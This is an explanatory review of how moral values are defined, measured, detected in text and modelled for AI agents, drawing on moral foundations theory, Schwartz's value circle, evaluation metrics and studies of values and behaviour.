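# Detecting and modelling human moral values from text and behaviour for AI systems

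## What are moral values, and what does it mean to detect or model them?

Moral values are the standards that people use to judge what is right, good or important. Most people recognise much the same values, such as kindness, fairness, loyalty and respect for tradition, but weigh them differently. Psychologists have measured those differences with questionnaires for decades. More recently, computer scientists have tried to infer them from posts, speeches, arguments and choices. Much of this work serves social research, for instance on how the two sides of the abortion debate argue. Some of it aims to give an AI agent a model of what people care about, so that its choices suit the people it acts for.

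In this literature, detecting a value usually means attaching a label such as "fairness" to a piece of text. Modelling values means representing how much weight a person or group gives each one, in a form a program can compute with.

### Values and their neighbours

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory supplies one of the two main sets of labels, gives a definition that most of the field could accept. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), he describes values as beliefs tied to feelings. They concern desirable goals, apply across situations, and serve as standards for judging actions and people. People also rank their values, and the ranking of the relevant ones guides what they do. Values differ from norms and attitudes mainly because they apply across situations. Honesty, for example, matters at work, in sport and among friends, whereas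 a norm or an attitude usually concerns a particular act or thing.

Values differ from preferences, norms, factual beliefs and moral judgements, and all five can arise in a single situation. Suppose Leila has waited an hour in a walk-in clinic when a man arrives, goes straight to the desk, and gets in ahead of her. She would like to be home by six, which is a preference because she likes one outcome better than another without making a claim about right and wrong. The clinic sees patients in order of arrival, and everyone there expects the others to respect that. This is a norm, and it holds whether or not Leila likes it. She thinks the man is impatient and has jumped the queue, which is a belief about the facts. She concludes that he has behaved badly, which is a moral judgement about one act. Her judgement rests on a value, the importance she gives to fairness, which she would also apply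 to a quarrel between her children or a tax reform.

Then the receptionist mentions that the man has chest pains. This changes Leila's belief and therefore her judgement, but not her values. She cared about people in pain all along, and the new fact made that concern relevant. It would have been wrong to conclude from her first reaction that she puts rules above suffering.

Values and norms can also conflict. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) treat values as internal motives and norms as external ones, and give the example of someone who gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it. An observer who saw only the vaccination would misjudge that person's values.

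### The five moral foundations

Most work on text takes its labels from moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement rests on a few intuitive concerns that all cultures share and each culture develops differently. *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis* (Reinig, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 116 papers and found that 84 relied on this theory. Schwartz's values made up under 6% of the theories in use, and about a fifth of the papers used no particular theory.

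The original version has five foundations, each with an opposite. The example sentences below all concern one imaginary event, a strike by hospital nurses.

| Foundation and opposite | Concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | Protecting others, above all the weak, from suffering | "Patients will lie in pain for hours while this goes on." |
| Fairness / cheating | Just treatment, rights and honest dealing | "They do the same work as agency staff for half the money." |
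| Loyalty / betrayal | Standing by one's group, family or country | "You don't walk out on your own team in midwinter." |
| Authority / subversion | Respect for rank, law and established order | "The court told them to go back, so they should go back." |
| Sanctity / degradation | Keeping body, conduct and sacred things from defilement | "Nursing is a holy calling, and this drags it through the mud." |

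The care sentence opposes the strike and the fairness sentence supports it. A foundation label records which concern a text appeals to, but not which side it takes. Many researchers split each foundation into two poles, so that "she nursed him for years" counts as care and "they left him to suffer" as harm. Reinig and colleagues found that 46% of the moral foundations papers in their survey used ten such labels and 38% used five.

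Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect persons. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are called the binding foundations because they hold groups together. Older papers write "ingroup" for loyalty, and many write "purity" for sanctity. Some researchers add liberty as a foundation. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues divide fairness into equality (equal shares and equal treatment) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit), and point out that one person can want both. Researchers still dispute how many foundations there are and how well they hold up across cultures.

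### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz proposed a broader set of ten basic values, derived from three kinds of need: the needs of individuals as organisms, people's need to interact smoothly, and the need of groups to survive. The list therefore includes aims, such as pleasure and excitement, that few people would call moral in the narrow sense. The table lists the values in their order around Schwartz's circle, so the values in the first and last rows are neighbours.

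| Value | Central goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
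| Security | Safety, order, stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

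Neighbours on the circle share a motive, and values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who chases personal success will often pass over people who need help, so achievement lies across from benevolence. Someone who seeks novelty wears away old customs, so stimulation lies across from tradition. (Tradition and conformity share a single wedge of the circle, with tradition on the outside.)

The circle also predicts that anything correlated with one value will correlate more weakly with neighbouring values and negatively with values on the opposite side. In a German sample that Schwartz reports, belief in discipline and obedience correlated at 0.54 with conformity, at about 0.3 with tradition and security, and at −0.40 with self-direction. The circle is a continuum, and the boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided it into nineteen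 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

The two schemes overlap, but their categories don't match exactly. "Authority" is the clearest example. In moral foundations theory it means deference to superiors, which is close to Schwartz's conformity. In Schwartz's own survey, "authority" is an item that measures power, the wish to be in charge.

### How the questionnaires ask and score

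Both theories come with a questionnaire, and its scores often serve as the reference against which researchers check an estimate of someone's values.

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) has two parts, both answered on a scale from 0 to 5. In the first, people rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the second, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." Each of the five foundations has six items, three from each part, and its score is their sum, from 0 to 30. Two further items, including one on whether being good at math is relevant to right and wrong, are used to detect people who are not paying attention. The five scores form a value profile. The average politically moderate American scores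 about 20 on care and on fairness, 16 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on sanctity.

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures values without mentioning them. Each portrait describes a person in a sentence or two ("It is important to him to be rich"), and respondents say how much like them this person is, choosing one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The version Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey, has 21 portraits: three for universalism and two for each of the other values. The raw score for a value is the mean of the responses to its portraits.

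Some people say that nearly every portrait is like them, so researchers correct for this by subtracting each person's mean rating from their scores. On a scale where 6 means "very much like me", suppose Ana's ratings average 5.0 over all 21 portraits and 5.3 on universalism, while Ben's average 3.5 overall and 4.7 on universalism. Their corrected universalism scores are +0.3 for Ana and +1.2 for Ben, so universalism ranks higher among Ben's priorities than among Ana's, although he gave it a lower raw rating. Schwartz slightly prefers to enter the personal mean as a control variable in the statistical analysis, which serves the same purpose. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* sums ratings without this correction, so a person who tends to choose high ratings scores high on all five foundations.

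The questionnaires are only decent measures of values. When students in Israel answered the portrait questionnaire again after two weeks, their two sets of scores correlated at between 0.66 and 0.88, depending on the value. A method that predicts such scores from text should not be expected to correlate with them more strongly than the two sets did with each other.

### Expressed values, held values and models for agents

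Labelling a text means finding the values it appeals to (expressed values), while estimating a person's values means finding the ones that person gives weight to (held values). Researchers may be tempted to find expressed values and report them as held values.

Correctly identifying the moral value expressed in a text can reveal little about how much weight the person who wrote or quoted it gives that value. For example, any competent labeller, human or machine, would mark the sentence "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" as authority. Psychologists wrote that sentence as an item for the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, to measure other people's values. A journalist might quote it from an interview with a minister she dislikes, a pupil might post it to mock the headmaster for getting a parking fine, and a candidate might read it to veterans because a speechwriter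 expected them to like it. The label would be correct in every case. The opposite error also happens, because people who hold a value firmly may see no need to mention it.

Most labelled data do not record who holds the value being labelled. Of the papers that Reinig and colleagues surveyed, 77 labelled whole documents, and only 9 marked who holds the moral sentiment and towards whom.

It is also hard to infer values from actions, because one action can involve several values. Schwartz notes that going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence all at once, while going against hedonism and self-direction. He concludes that inferring a person's priorities from specific attitudes takes a large number of questions across many areas of life. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, object that questionnaires draw incomplete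 and hypothetical answers that do not reflect real behaviour. Schwartz is less worried. He cites studies in Finland and Israel in which people's wish to look good was unrelated to how important they said their values were. He also lists many behaviours, including voting, that correlate with questionnaire scores as predicted. Liscio and colleagues would combine what people do with the reasons they give for it, which seems sensible, though people can also tailor their reasons to an audience.

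A model that an agent acts on needs something more: a link from values to the options in front of it. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, build that link out of two sets of numbers. One says how well each course of action serves each value. The other is a set of weights for each person, which add up to 1. The agent scores a course of action *x* for person *j* as

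score(*x*) = *w*₁*a*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*a*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₘ*a*ₘ(*x*),

where *a*ᵢ(*x*) is how well *x* serves value *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight that person *j* gives to it. Imagine a booking agent at Leila's clinic. Keeping the order of arrival serves fairness at 0.9 and care at 0.2; moving up a patient in pain serves fairness at 0.4 and care at 0.9. For someone with weights of 0.7 on fairness and 0.3 on care, keeping the order wins by 0.69 to 0.55. With the weights reversed it loses by 0.41 to 0.75.

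The agent can get either set of numbers wrong. It may misjudge how much Leila cares about fairness, or what fairness requires in a waiting room. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means in practice and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. This is plausible in a clinic but doubtful in politics, where some people take fairness to mean equal shares and others take it to mean reward for effort.

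### The three steps of value inference

Liscio and colleagues use the term "value inference" for the whole process of deriving a ranking of values from behaviour, and they divide it into three steps. Identification means finding the values that matter in a given setting, since general lists are too broad for most practical decisions. Estimation means working out how each person ranks those values. Aggregation means combining the individual rankings into one for the group.

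Their example is a public consultation on COVID-19 rules, in which the system's ranking for one participant, Amber, differs sharply from the group's. Her views may be unusual, the list of values may have left out something she cares about, the system may have misread her posts, or she may dispute how it computed the group's ranking. They want software to ask Amber about these possibilities instead of deciding for her, because people often do not know their own priorities until a concrete case makes them choose.

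Choosing how to aggregate people's values is an ethical decision, though it looks like a technical one. Suppose five people give safety, relative to freedom, weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. A utilitarian rule, in the sense used here, picks the weight with the smallest total distance from all five, which is the median, 0.3. An egalitarian rule picks the weight that minimizes the largest single distance, which is the midpoint of the extremes, 0.55. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) describes a method in which one parameter, *p*, adjusts the rule between the two, from utilitarian at *p* = 1 to egalitarian at *p* = ∞.

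The egalitarian figure keeps the fifth person from being ignored, but it also lets that person steer the result. Falsely reporting 1.0 instead of 0.9 moves the midpoint from 0.55 to 0.6 but doesn't change the median. Liscio and colleagues warn of this weakness. Nobody in the group holds a view near 0.55 either, so more recent work, including that of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, looks for several clusters of like-minded people and gives each cluster its own set of weights.

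### Scoring a system that labels text

Value labelling is usually a multi-label task, meaning that a text can have several labels, one, or none. For example, "You don't cheat your own teammates" appeals to both loyalty and fairness. In the simplest setup, the system outputs a separate yes or no for each value, and researchers compare these outputs with labels from human annotators, who often disagree with each other.

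Suppose that a system looks for loyalty in 1,000 posts, of which 100 contain it according to the annotators.

| | System flags loyalty | System does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty present | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Loyalty absent | 60 | 840 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that contain loyalty, which is 60 of 120, or 0.50. Recall is the share of loyalty posts that the system finds, which is 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower one. The false negative rate is the share of loyalty posts that the system misses, which is 40 of 100, or 0.40. The false positive rate is the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, which is 60 of 900, or about 0.07.

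Plain accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The system above gets 900 of 1,000 right, so its accuracy is 0.90, but a program that never flagged anything would also score 0.90. Balanced accuracy separates the two by averaging the success rate on posts with loyalty and the success rate on posts without it. The system scores (0.60 + 0.93) / 2, or 0.77, and the program that never flags anything scores 0.50, the same as random guessing.

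F1 depends on how common a value is in the texts being classified. If half of the posts contained loyalty instead of a tenth, and both error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 0.90 and F1 to 0.72 without any improvement in the system. Balanced accuracy would stay at 0.77. Moral language is rare in some collections and common in others, so a difference in F1 between two collections may reflect the collections more than the systems.

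## How well do the theories of moral values hold up?

The scoring example above depends on loyalty being a sensible category to look for. A high F1 score can't show that it is, because software can agree perfectly with annotators about a badly defined category. The label's value also depends on whether the theory behind it is sound. Moral foundations theory has held up fairly well as a list of concerns that people moralise. Its division into individualizing and binding foundations has held up less well, as have some of its comparisons between countries.

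### From three ethics to six foundations

The theory grew out of anthropology. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues reported that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because they believed death brings a kind of pollution. Western psychologists of the time mostly equated morality with justice and harm, and their theories did not easily account for such a rule. Shweder accounted for it by dividing morality into three "ethics": autonomy (harm and rights), community (duty and hierarchy) and divinity (the sacred and the natural order).

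Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias then asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that offend without hurting anyone, such as cutting up a flag to clean the bathroom. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development*, Americans and better-off people answered mostly in terms of autonomy, while the Brazilian participants saw morality more broadly.

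In 2004, Haidt and Craig Joseph turned these findings into a theory that traced the concerns cultures share to evolution. Their early list had suffering, reciprocity, hierarchy and purity, and loyalty later became a separate entry. In UK World Values Survey's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, Mohammad Atari and Haidt break the theory into four claims that evidence could refute: some of morality is organised before experience, culture then modifies it, intuition comes before reasoning, and there are several foundations. Questionnaires can test whether people's concerns fall into several groups and how cultures differ, but they cannot show that any part of morality is innate.

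Moral foundations theory leaves the number of foundations open, which makes it easy to improve but also hard to refute. Its proponents have written that there may be 74 foundations, or 122, or 27, or only five. A candidate has to meet five criteria: people commonly judge others by it, they react to it automatically, it is found in many cultures, it shows signs of innate preparedness, and it has a plausible evolutionary explanation. Haidt added liberty in 2012, but it never entered the main questionnaire.

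### The 2023 revision

Atari and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire because the original had performed poorly outside the West. They wrote 116 candidate statements and cut them to 50 in stages, using answers from 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave those 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, and kept 36, six per foundation. Finally, they compared the old and new versions on 1,410 people, most of them American.

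The main change was splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. One equality item is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income," and one proportionality item is "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." The two are not opposite ends of a single scale, because people who scored high on one did not tend to score low on the other. The scores correlated at 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium, where they were almost unrelated, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

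The new scales are also more reliable. Internal consistency measures how closely the answers to one scale's items correlate, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. Among the 1,410 people who took both versions, it rose from 0.70 to 0.89 for care. It was 0.67 for the old fairness scale, compared with 0.87 for the new equality scale and 0.78 for the new proportionality scale. The new version also explained more of the variation in 30 related scores, such as empathy and religiosity (37% compared with 30%), although these scores were also self-reported.

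Countries differed most on purity (sanctity), with Egypt averaging 4.19 and Ireland 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 5. Purity was also most closely tied to a country's cultural distance from the United States. Japan scored lowest of the 19 countries on the other five foundations, which might reflect a habit of avoiding strong answers more than a weaker morality.

Comparisons between countries only work if people with the same level of concern for a foundation answer its items the same way everywhere. Atari and colleagues tested this, accepting a scale if no more than 25% of its items' baseline ratings differed between countries. Purity failed, at 39.5%, and loyalty only just passed, at 24.6%. The most problematic item compared the human body to a temple. Purity scores are therefore the least safe to compare, even though countries seem to differ most on purity.

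The grouping into individualizing and binding foundations held up less well. In 16 of the 19 countries, the researchers found that all the foundations fell into a single cluster. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed a separate cluster, roughly as the theory's creators had found in America. In Peru, equality paired with purity.

Researchers disagree about whether the original questionnaire works well across cultures. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, tested its short form in 30 societies and found the same five foundations in "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) as in the rest. Atari and colleagues object that dividing countries into two groups hides most of the variation, and they cite a study of 27 countries in which the short form failed the same kind of test. Kara-Yakoubian (2024),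 in *Decoding morality across cultures*, points out that everyone in Atari and colleagues' own samples was educated enough to complete a survey online, so the real differences between societies may well be larger.

### Do liberals and conservatives have different moralities?

Moral foundations theory became famous for claiming that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give weight to all five foundations. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) pooled 605 effect sizes from 89 samples, with 33,804 independent participants. It also analysed data from about 193,000 volunteers on YourMorals.org, a website that has supplied much of the theory's data.

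*Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* (Young, 2021) reports that the two groups differed in the predicted direction, but that the size of the differences held up less well. Effects among the YourMorals volunteers were about double those in the other samples, probably because people who seek out a morality quiz hold stronger views than most. Conservative women placed about as much value on care as liberal women did. Among Black Americans, conservatism was only very weakly linked to authority and sanctity.

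Most of those samples came from the United States. In *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, Castilla-Estévez (2026) pooled 46 studies from elsewhere, covering 96,851 people in 89 countries, plus Hong Kong and Taiwan. He describes his effect sizes as quite similar to those of Kivikangas and colleagues. The last column below shows the squared correlation.

| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | Variance shared |
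|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 13% |

These differences between group averages are real but far too small to support the strong claim that liberals do not see loyalty, authority and purity as moral matters at all. Someone's politics is a poor guide to their moral values, especially how much they value care.

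The correlations also vary a lot around their averages. If the true correlations are normally distributed with the variance that Castilla-Estévez estimates, the correlation between care and conservatism would range from about −0.41 to 0.12 across most populations, so in some places it would vanish or reverse. He finds that links with politics tend to be stronger in individualistic cultures and weaker in traditional ones, though no cultural measure helped explain the results for care or loyalty. The standard 30-item questionnaire also produced stronger links than other instruments for every foundation except care, which suggests that some of the political gap comes from how the items are worded.

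It is also unclear whether moral foundations shape political ideology or the reverse. Peter Hatemi and colleagues followed the same people over time and found that ideology predicted later moral foundations, but foundations did not predict later ideology. If that is right, the moral foundations questionnaire partly measures how people have adjusted their morals to fit their politics.

### One concern, seven, or ten

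Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that moral judgement rests on perceived harm rather than on separate foundations. In their view, people judge an act immoral when they see someone deliberately harming a vulnerable victim, and they disagree about who can be harmed and by what. Their best argument is that "harmless" wrongs seldom look harmless to the people who condemn them. A person outraged by flag-burning may be thinking of bereaved families, and one who condemns blasphemy may believe that it damages souls. Perceived harm would then explain the various moral concerns that moral foundations theory only lists.

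Atari and colleagues reply that this view's main strength is its simplicity. Nobody has explained why humans should have only one kind of moral concern, and Western researchers developed the idea among Western people. In the Brazilian work, among those who condemned the offensive acts, emotional reactions predicted the judgement better than beliefs about harm did. Gray and Schein can answer that people perceive harm intuitively and may not report it when asked. That is possible, but once harm includes damage to souls and nations, it is hard to think of a moral judgement that would count against the theory.

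Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. He uses game theory to derive seven: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. His list therefore has a principled basis, which the list of moral foundations lacks. It also includes family duty, courage and ownership, none of which has its own foundation. Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies and found that people almost always regarded these behaviours as good. However, the theory has no separate place for purity concerns such as the Brahmin son's haircut, although purity varies more between countries than any other foundation. Kindness to a stranger who can never repay it also fits the theory awkwardly.

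Schwartz's theory describes values in general more than it offers a rival account of morality. Its advantage over a plain list is that it arranges values in a circle showing which ones conflict, but matching its labels to moral foundations is risky. In the final study by Atari and colleagues, authority scores correlated at 0.76 with a set of Schwartz items about tradition, obedience and social order, so those two are closely related. But benevolence correlated almost as strongly with authority (0.48) as with care (0.50), so treating "benevolence" as "care" when merging two datasets will mislabel much of the data.

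All of these schemes start from a list written by someone other than the people being studied. The bottom-up alternative is to ask those people directly. Atari and colleagues interviewed people in Iran and found concerns much like the foundations. They also found *qeirat*, which matches none of the foundations and is a sense of honour tied to protecting female relatives, partners, the wider family and the nation. Liscio and colleagues' proposed identification step applies the same idea to a single setting. A list made this way fits the people it came from, but it depends on who took part and is hard to compare with lists from elsewhere.

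### What the choice of theory changes for a detector

Take the sentence "My grandfather built this shop, and the council has no right to take it." A reasonable labeller could choose as follows.

| Scheme | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations, 2023 version | Proportionality | He earned the shop through his own work |
| Schwartz's ten values | Security | The family stands to lose its livelihood |
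| Morality as cooperation | Property, family | The shop belongs to them and came down through the family |

None of these labels is wrong, but they leave out the sentence's main point because the foundations have no label for ownership. With the original five foundations, the label would be fairness, the same as for a sentence demanding equal pay for all. Someone who follows Gray and Schein would look for the victim and identify the family.

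Which texts count as moral also depends on the theory. "I want to see the world before I settle down" expresses the value of stimulation on Schwartz's circle but no value in the other two schemes. A finding that 40% of one collection of texts and 20% of another contain values means little if the researchers used different lists of values.

Values missing from a scheme are harder to notice than wrong labels. If a scheme has no label for honour, annotators cannot mark it, and a system's failure to detect it does not lower measured recall. The only way to find such gaps is to read the texts marked as having no value, preferably with people from the community that wrote them. If researchers are unsure how fine the labels should be, starting with fine ones is safer, because they can later merge equality and proportionality into "fairness" but cannot split "fairness" without rereading everything.

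Comparing labels across countries requires separate evidence that they mean the same thing in each country. Atari and colleagues tested questionnaire answers, and passing their tests does not prove that "loyalty" means the same thing in Egyptian and Irish posts. Purity requires the most caution because it fails the tests even on the questionnaire. Grouping the labels into individualizing and binding is risky in any country where the foundations form a single cluster.

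Finding care in liberal texts and authority in conservative ones is also a poor test of a detector. An early study of sermons found roughly that pattern, but when Jeremy Frimer repeated the analysis on a much larger scale, only about 30% of the results held and the effects were about 38 times smaller. A detector that finds little difference between the two sides could therefore be working well.

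## Do moral values change how people interpret events and what they do?

A model of someone's moral values is useful to an AI agent only if those values help predict how the person reacts and behaves. They do, but most of the effects are small. People who give more weight to care find online comments slightly more offensive and give more to charity. For much everyday conduct, though, a person's general values predict what they will do only a little better than guessing. Most of the evidence is correlational, and much of it relies on self-reports.

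### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

Haidt's social intuitionist model (2001) describes how values could affect judgement. Someone sees an event, feels at once that it is right or wrong, and only then looks for reasons. These reasons serve mainly to influence other people and can trigger new intuitions in them, but people seldom reason their way out of their own intuitions. In this model, a moral foundation is a kind of sensitivity. A person with a strong concern for loyalty may feel betrayed when a colleague leaves for a competitor, while someone else sees only a change of job.

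Haidt's main evidence is "moral dumbfounding". He and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, without harm to either. Most people strongly condemned this but could not explain why.

Rationalists such as the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg hold that people reach moral judgements largely by reasoning from principles. Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene point to evidence that reasoning can counteract automatic biases, and Paul Bloom argues that intuition alone cannot explain why moral values change over history. Other critics say that Haidt misread his participants, who may have seen harm in the story despite being told there was none, as Gray and Schein would expect. This is a good objection to the dumbfounding studies, but it doesn't show that participants' reasons came before their feelings. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since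 Haidt accepts that reflection occasionally changes a judgement.

If Haidt is even partly right, the reasons people write down are an unreliable guide to what led them to a view. A woman may write that closing a factory is "unfair to people who gave it thirty years" when her first reaction was distress at the thought of her neighbours losing their jobs. Labelling her sentence "fairness" would be correct, but it would not explain how she reached her judgement. This also weakens Liscio and colleagues' proposal to combine people's choices with their stated reasons, because people may have found the reasons after choosing.

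### How offensive a comment seems

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments in English, then fill in the 2023 version of the moral foundations questionnaire. Each person rated 40 comments from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"). Average ratings ran from 0.80 in Oceania and in the region around China to 1.19 in Arab countries. The differences persisted when the researchers controlled for age, gender or social status. Giving half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences only slightly.

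Care and purity were the two foundations that helped explain the regional differences. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between region and offence each foundation score explained. The estimates were −0.034 for care and −0.007 for purity. A single figure for eight regions is hard to interpret, but both are small compared with the gap of 0.39 between the highest and lowest regions. Values therefore seem to account for only part of the regional pattern. Region also still had an effect when the researchers repeated the analysis without China, whose participants had found unusually few comments offensive.

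People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points. Two people from the same country at opposite ends of the 1-to-5 care scale would therefore differ by only about half a point.

Care and purity explain a small part of the individual differences in ratings. Those differences accounted for 39.5% of the variation, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region, but they include everything that distinguishes one rater from another, including mood and a habit of choosing high numbers. The study also can't show that values caused the ratings. People answered the questionnaire straight after reading 40 comments, many of them unpleasant, which may have affected their answers.

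A follow-up on the same participants, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people with similar values find the same comments offensive. It sorted participants into six clusters by moral profile, then divided the agreement within each cluster by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. Only one of the six moral clusters had a ratio significantly above 1 (1.46), compared with six of the eight regions. Agreement was low in every group, and in the cluster that endorsed the questionnaire's statements least, members agreed less with each other than with outsiders (0.75).

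A person's region was therefore a better guide to shared perceptions than their moral profile. One possible reason is that the clusters partly reflect how readily people agree with statements, since one cluster endorsed all six foundations strongly and another endorsed hardly any. Subtracting each person's mean rating, as Schwartz does, might have produced more meaningful clusters. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and least about comments that a classifier had selected for their moral language.

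### Fitting the argument to the audience

Experiments on moral reframing come closer to showing cause and effect, because researchers randomly assign the messages people read. Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's values, even if the speaker's own reasons are different. In 2013 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested environmental messages that stressed either harm to nature or the impurity of a polluted world. The purity message narrowed the gap between conservatives and liberals on the environment. In 2015 they described same-sex couples to conservatives as "proud and patriotic Americans" and found more support for same-sex marriage. Later experiments (including Wolsko and colleagues, 2016; Hurst and Stern, 2020) also found that appeals to binding foundations reduced political division over the environment. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support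 for political candidates* extended the method to the 2016 US presidential election, with messages meant to make voters less attached to their own party's candidate.

These experiments show that the wording of a message can change attitudes. They are weaker evidence that the reader's values produce the change, because they typically group people by politics, which is a poor guide to an individual's values. A purity message may persuade conservatives because it sounds like something their own side would say. A better test would measure each reader's concern for purity beforehand and check whether the message works best on those who score highest. People may also agree with a message on a survey without acting on it.

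Baldwin and Lammers reported in 2016 that conservatives respond better to environmental messages about restoring the past than to messages about the future, but two later teams could not reproduce some of their results. Although this technique doesn't rely on moral foundations, it was also meant to persuade conservatives, so the failed replications are a reason not to rely on a single reframing experiment.

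Research on other kinds of moral wording gives a sense of how large such effects can be. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments that described the same moral problem in terms of gains or losses, such as lives saved or lives lost. The wording shifted judgements by half a standard deviation when different people saw the two versions, though there were signs of publication bias. Moral reminders, such as a charity's appeal to conscience, had a smaller average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation across more than 400 studies. They significantly backfired in 12% of those studies. The meta-analysis *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026) describes the evidence that moral appeals change behaviour as mixed. None of these figures measures the benefit of matching a message to someone's values, which could be larger or smaller.

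Moral wording is also associated with directly observable behaviour. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion* combined 27 studies of online messages and found that each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 12% more sharing. This is evidence about which messages spread, but it provides very little evidence about the values of the people who share them.

### Giving, donating and protecting others

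Charity is one of the areas where moral foundations predict behaviour best. *Moral Foundations Theory and the Psychology of Charitable Giving* (Nilsson, Erlandsson and Västfjäll, 2020) found that people with stronger individualizing concerns were more likely to volunteer for charity, while those with stronger binding concerns were less likely to volunteer or donate. Controlling for politics, religiosity and demographics weakened the link between moral foundations and giving but did not remove it.

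In an earlier study, *The congruency between moral foundations and intentions to donate*, the same team (Nilsson, Erlandsson and Västfjäll, 2016) checked whether the pattern extends from what people report to what they do. They asked 1,008 people about their donations and their willingness to help migrants who were begging. They also ran two experiments, with 126 and 200 participants, in which people could actually give to cancer treatment or hunger relief. Individualizing concerns predicted helping in both the self-reports and the experiments.

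Which charity someone gives to may be better evidence of their values than whether they give. Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues found that people who gave to organisations for outsiders, such as international aid, were more willing to help beggars, while people who gave to organisations for their own group were slightly less willing. A system that recorded only whether people donate to charity would not distinguish these two groups.

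Donating a kidney to a stranger demands much more of a person, and researchers can study it without relying on people's own accounts of their generosity. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 people who had donated with 58 similar people who had not. Of the five moral foundations, only care distinguished the two groups. Each additional point on care multiplied the odds of being a donor by 2.17, but with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.08 to 4.34. The researchers had also expected donors to score higher on fairness and lower on loyalty and purity, but found no such differences. Donors also did not differ on universalism, benevolence or the other Schwartz values the researchers had made predictions about.

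Kidney donors were more likely than others to endorse impartial beneficence, the view that one should help strangers as much as people one is close to. On average, this more specific belief contributed about twice as much as care to distinguishing donors from others (0.052 compared with 0.026). However, the donors answered after their operations, so giving a kidney may have strengthened the views that seemed to explain it.

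Even if real, a difference of this size is of little use for identifying donors. Americans made 473 such donations in 2021, or about one for every 550,000 adults. If the odds ratio is right, someone who scores a point higher on care has roughly a one in 250,000 chance of donating.

During the pandemic, researchers could study decisions that nearly everyone had to make. Pizza, Ronfard and colleagues (2023), in *Why we should care about moral foundations*, surveyed 453 parents in Canada, the UK and the US around the start of 2021. They asked about effective precautions, such as wearing a mask in a shop, and ineffective ones, such as wearing a mask alone outdoors. In Canada and the UK, no moral foundation predicted effective precautions. In the US, concern about harm to others and respect for authority predicted more of them, and concern for liberty predicted fewer. Respect for authority predicted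 ineffective precautions in all three countries. With each additional point on purity, the odds that parents intended to get vaccinated themselves fell by more than half.

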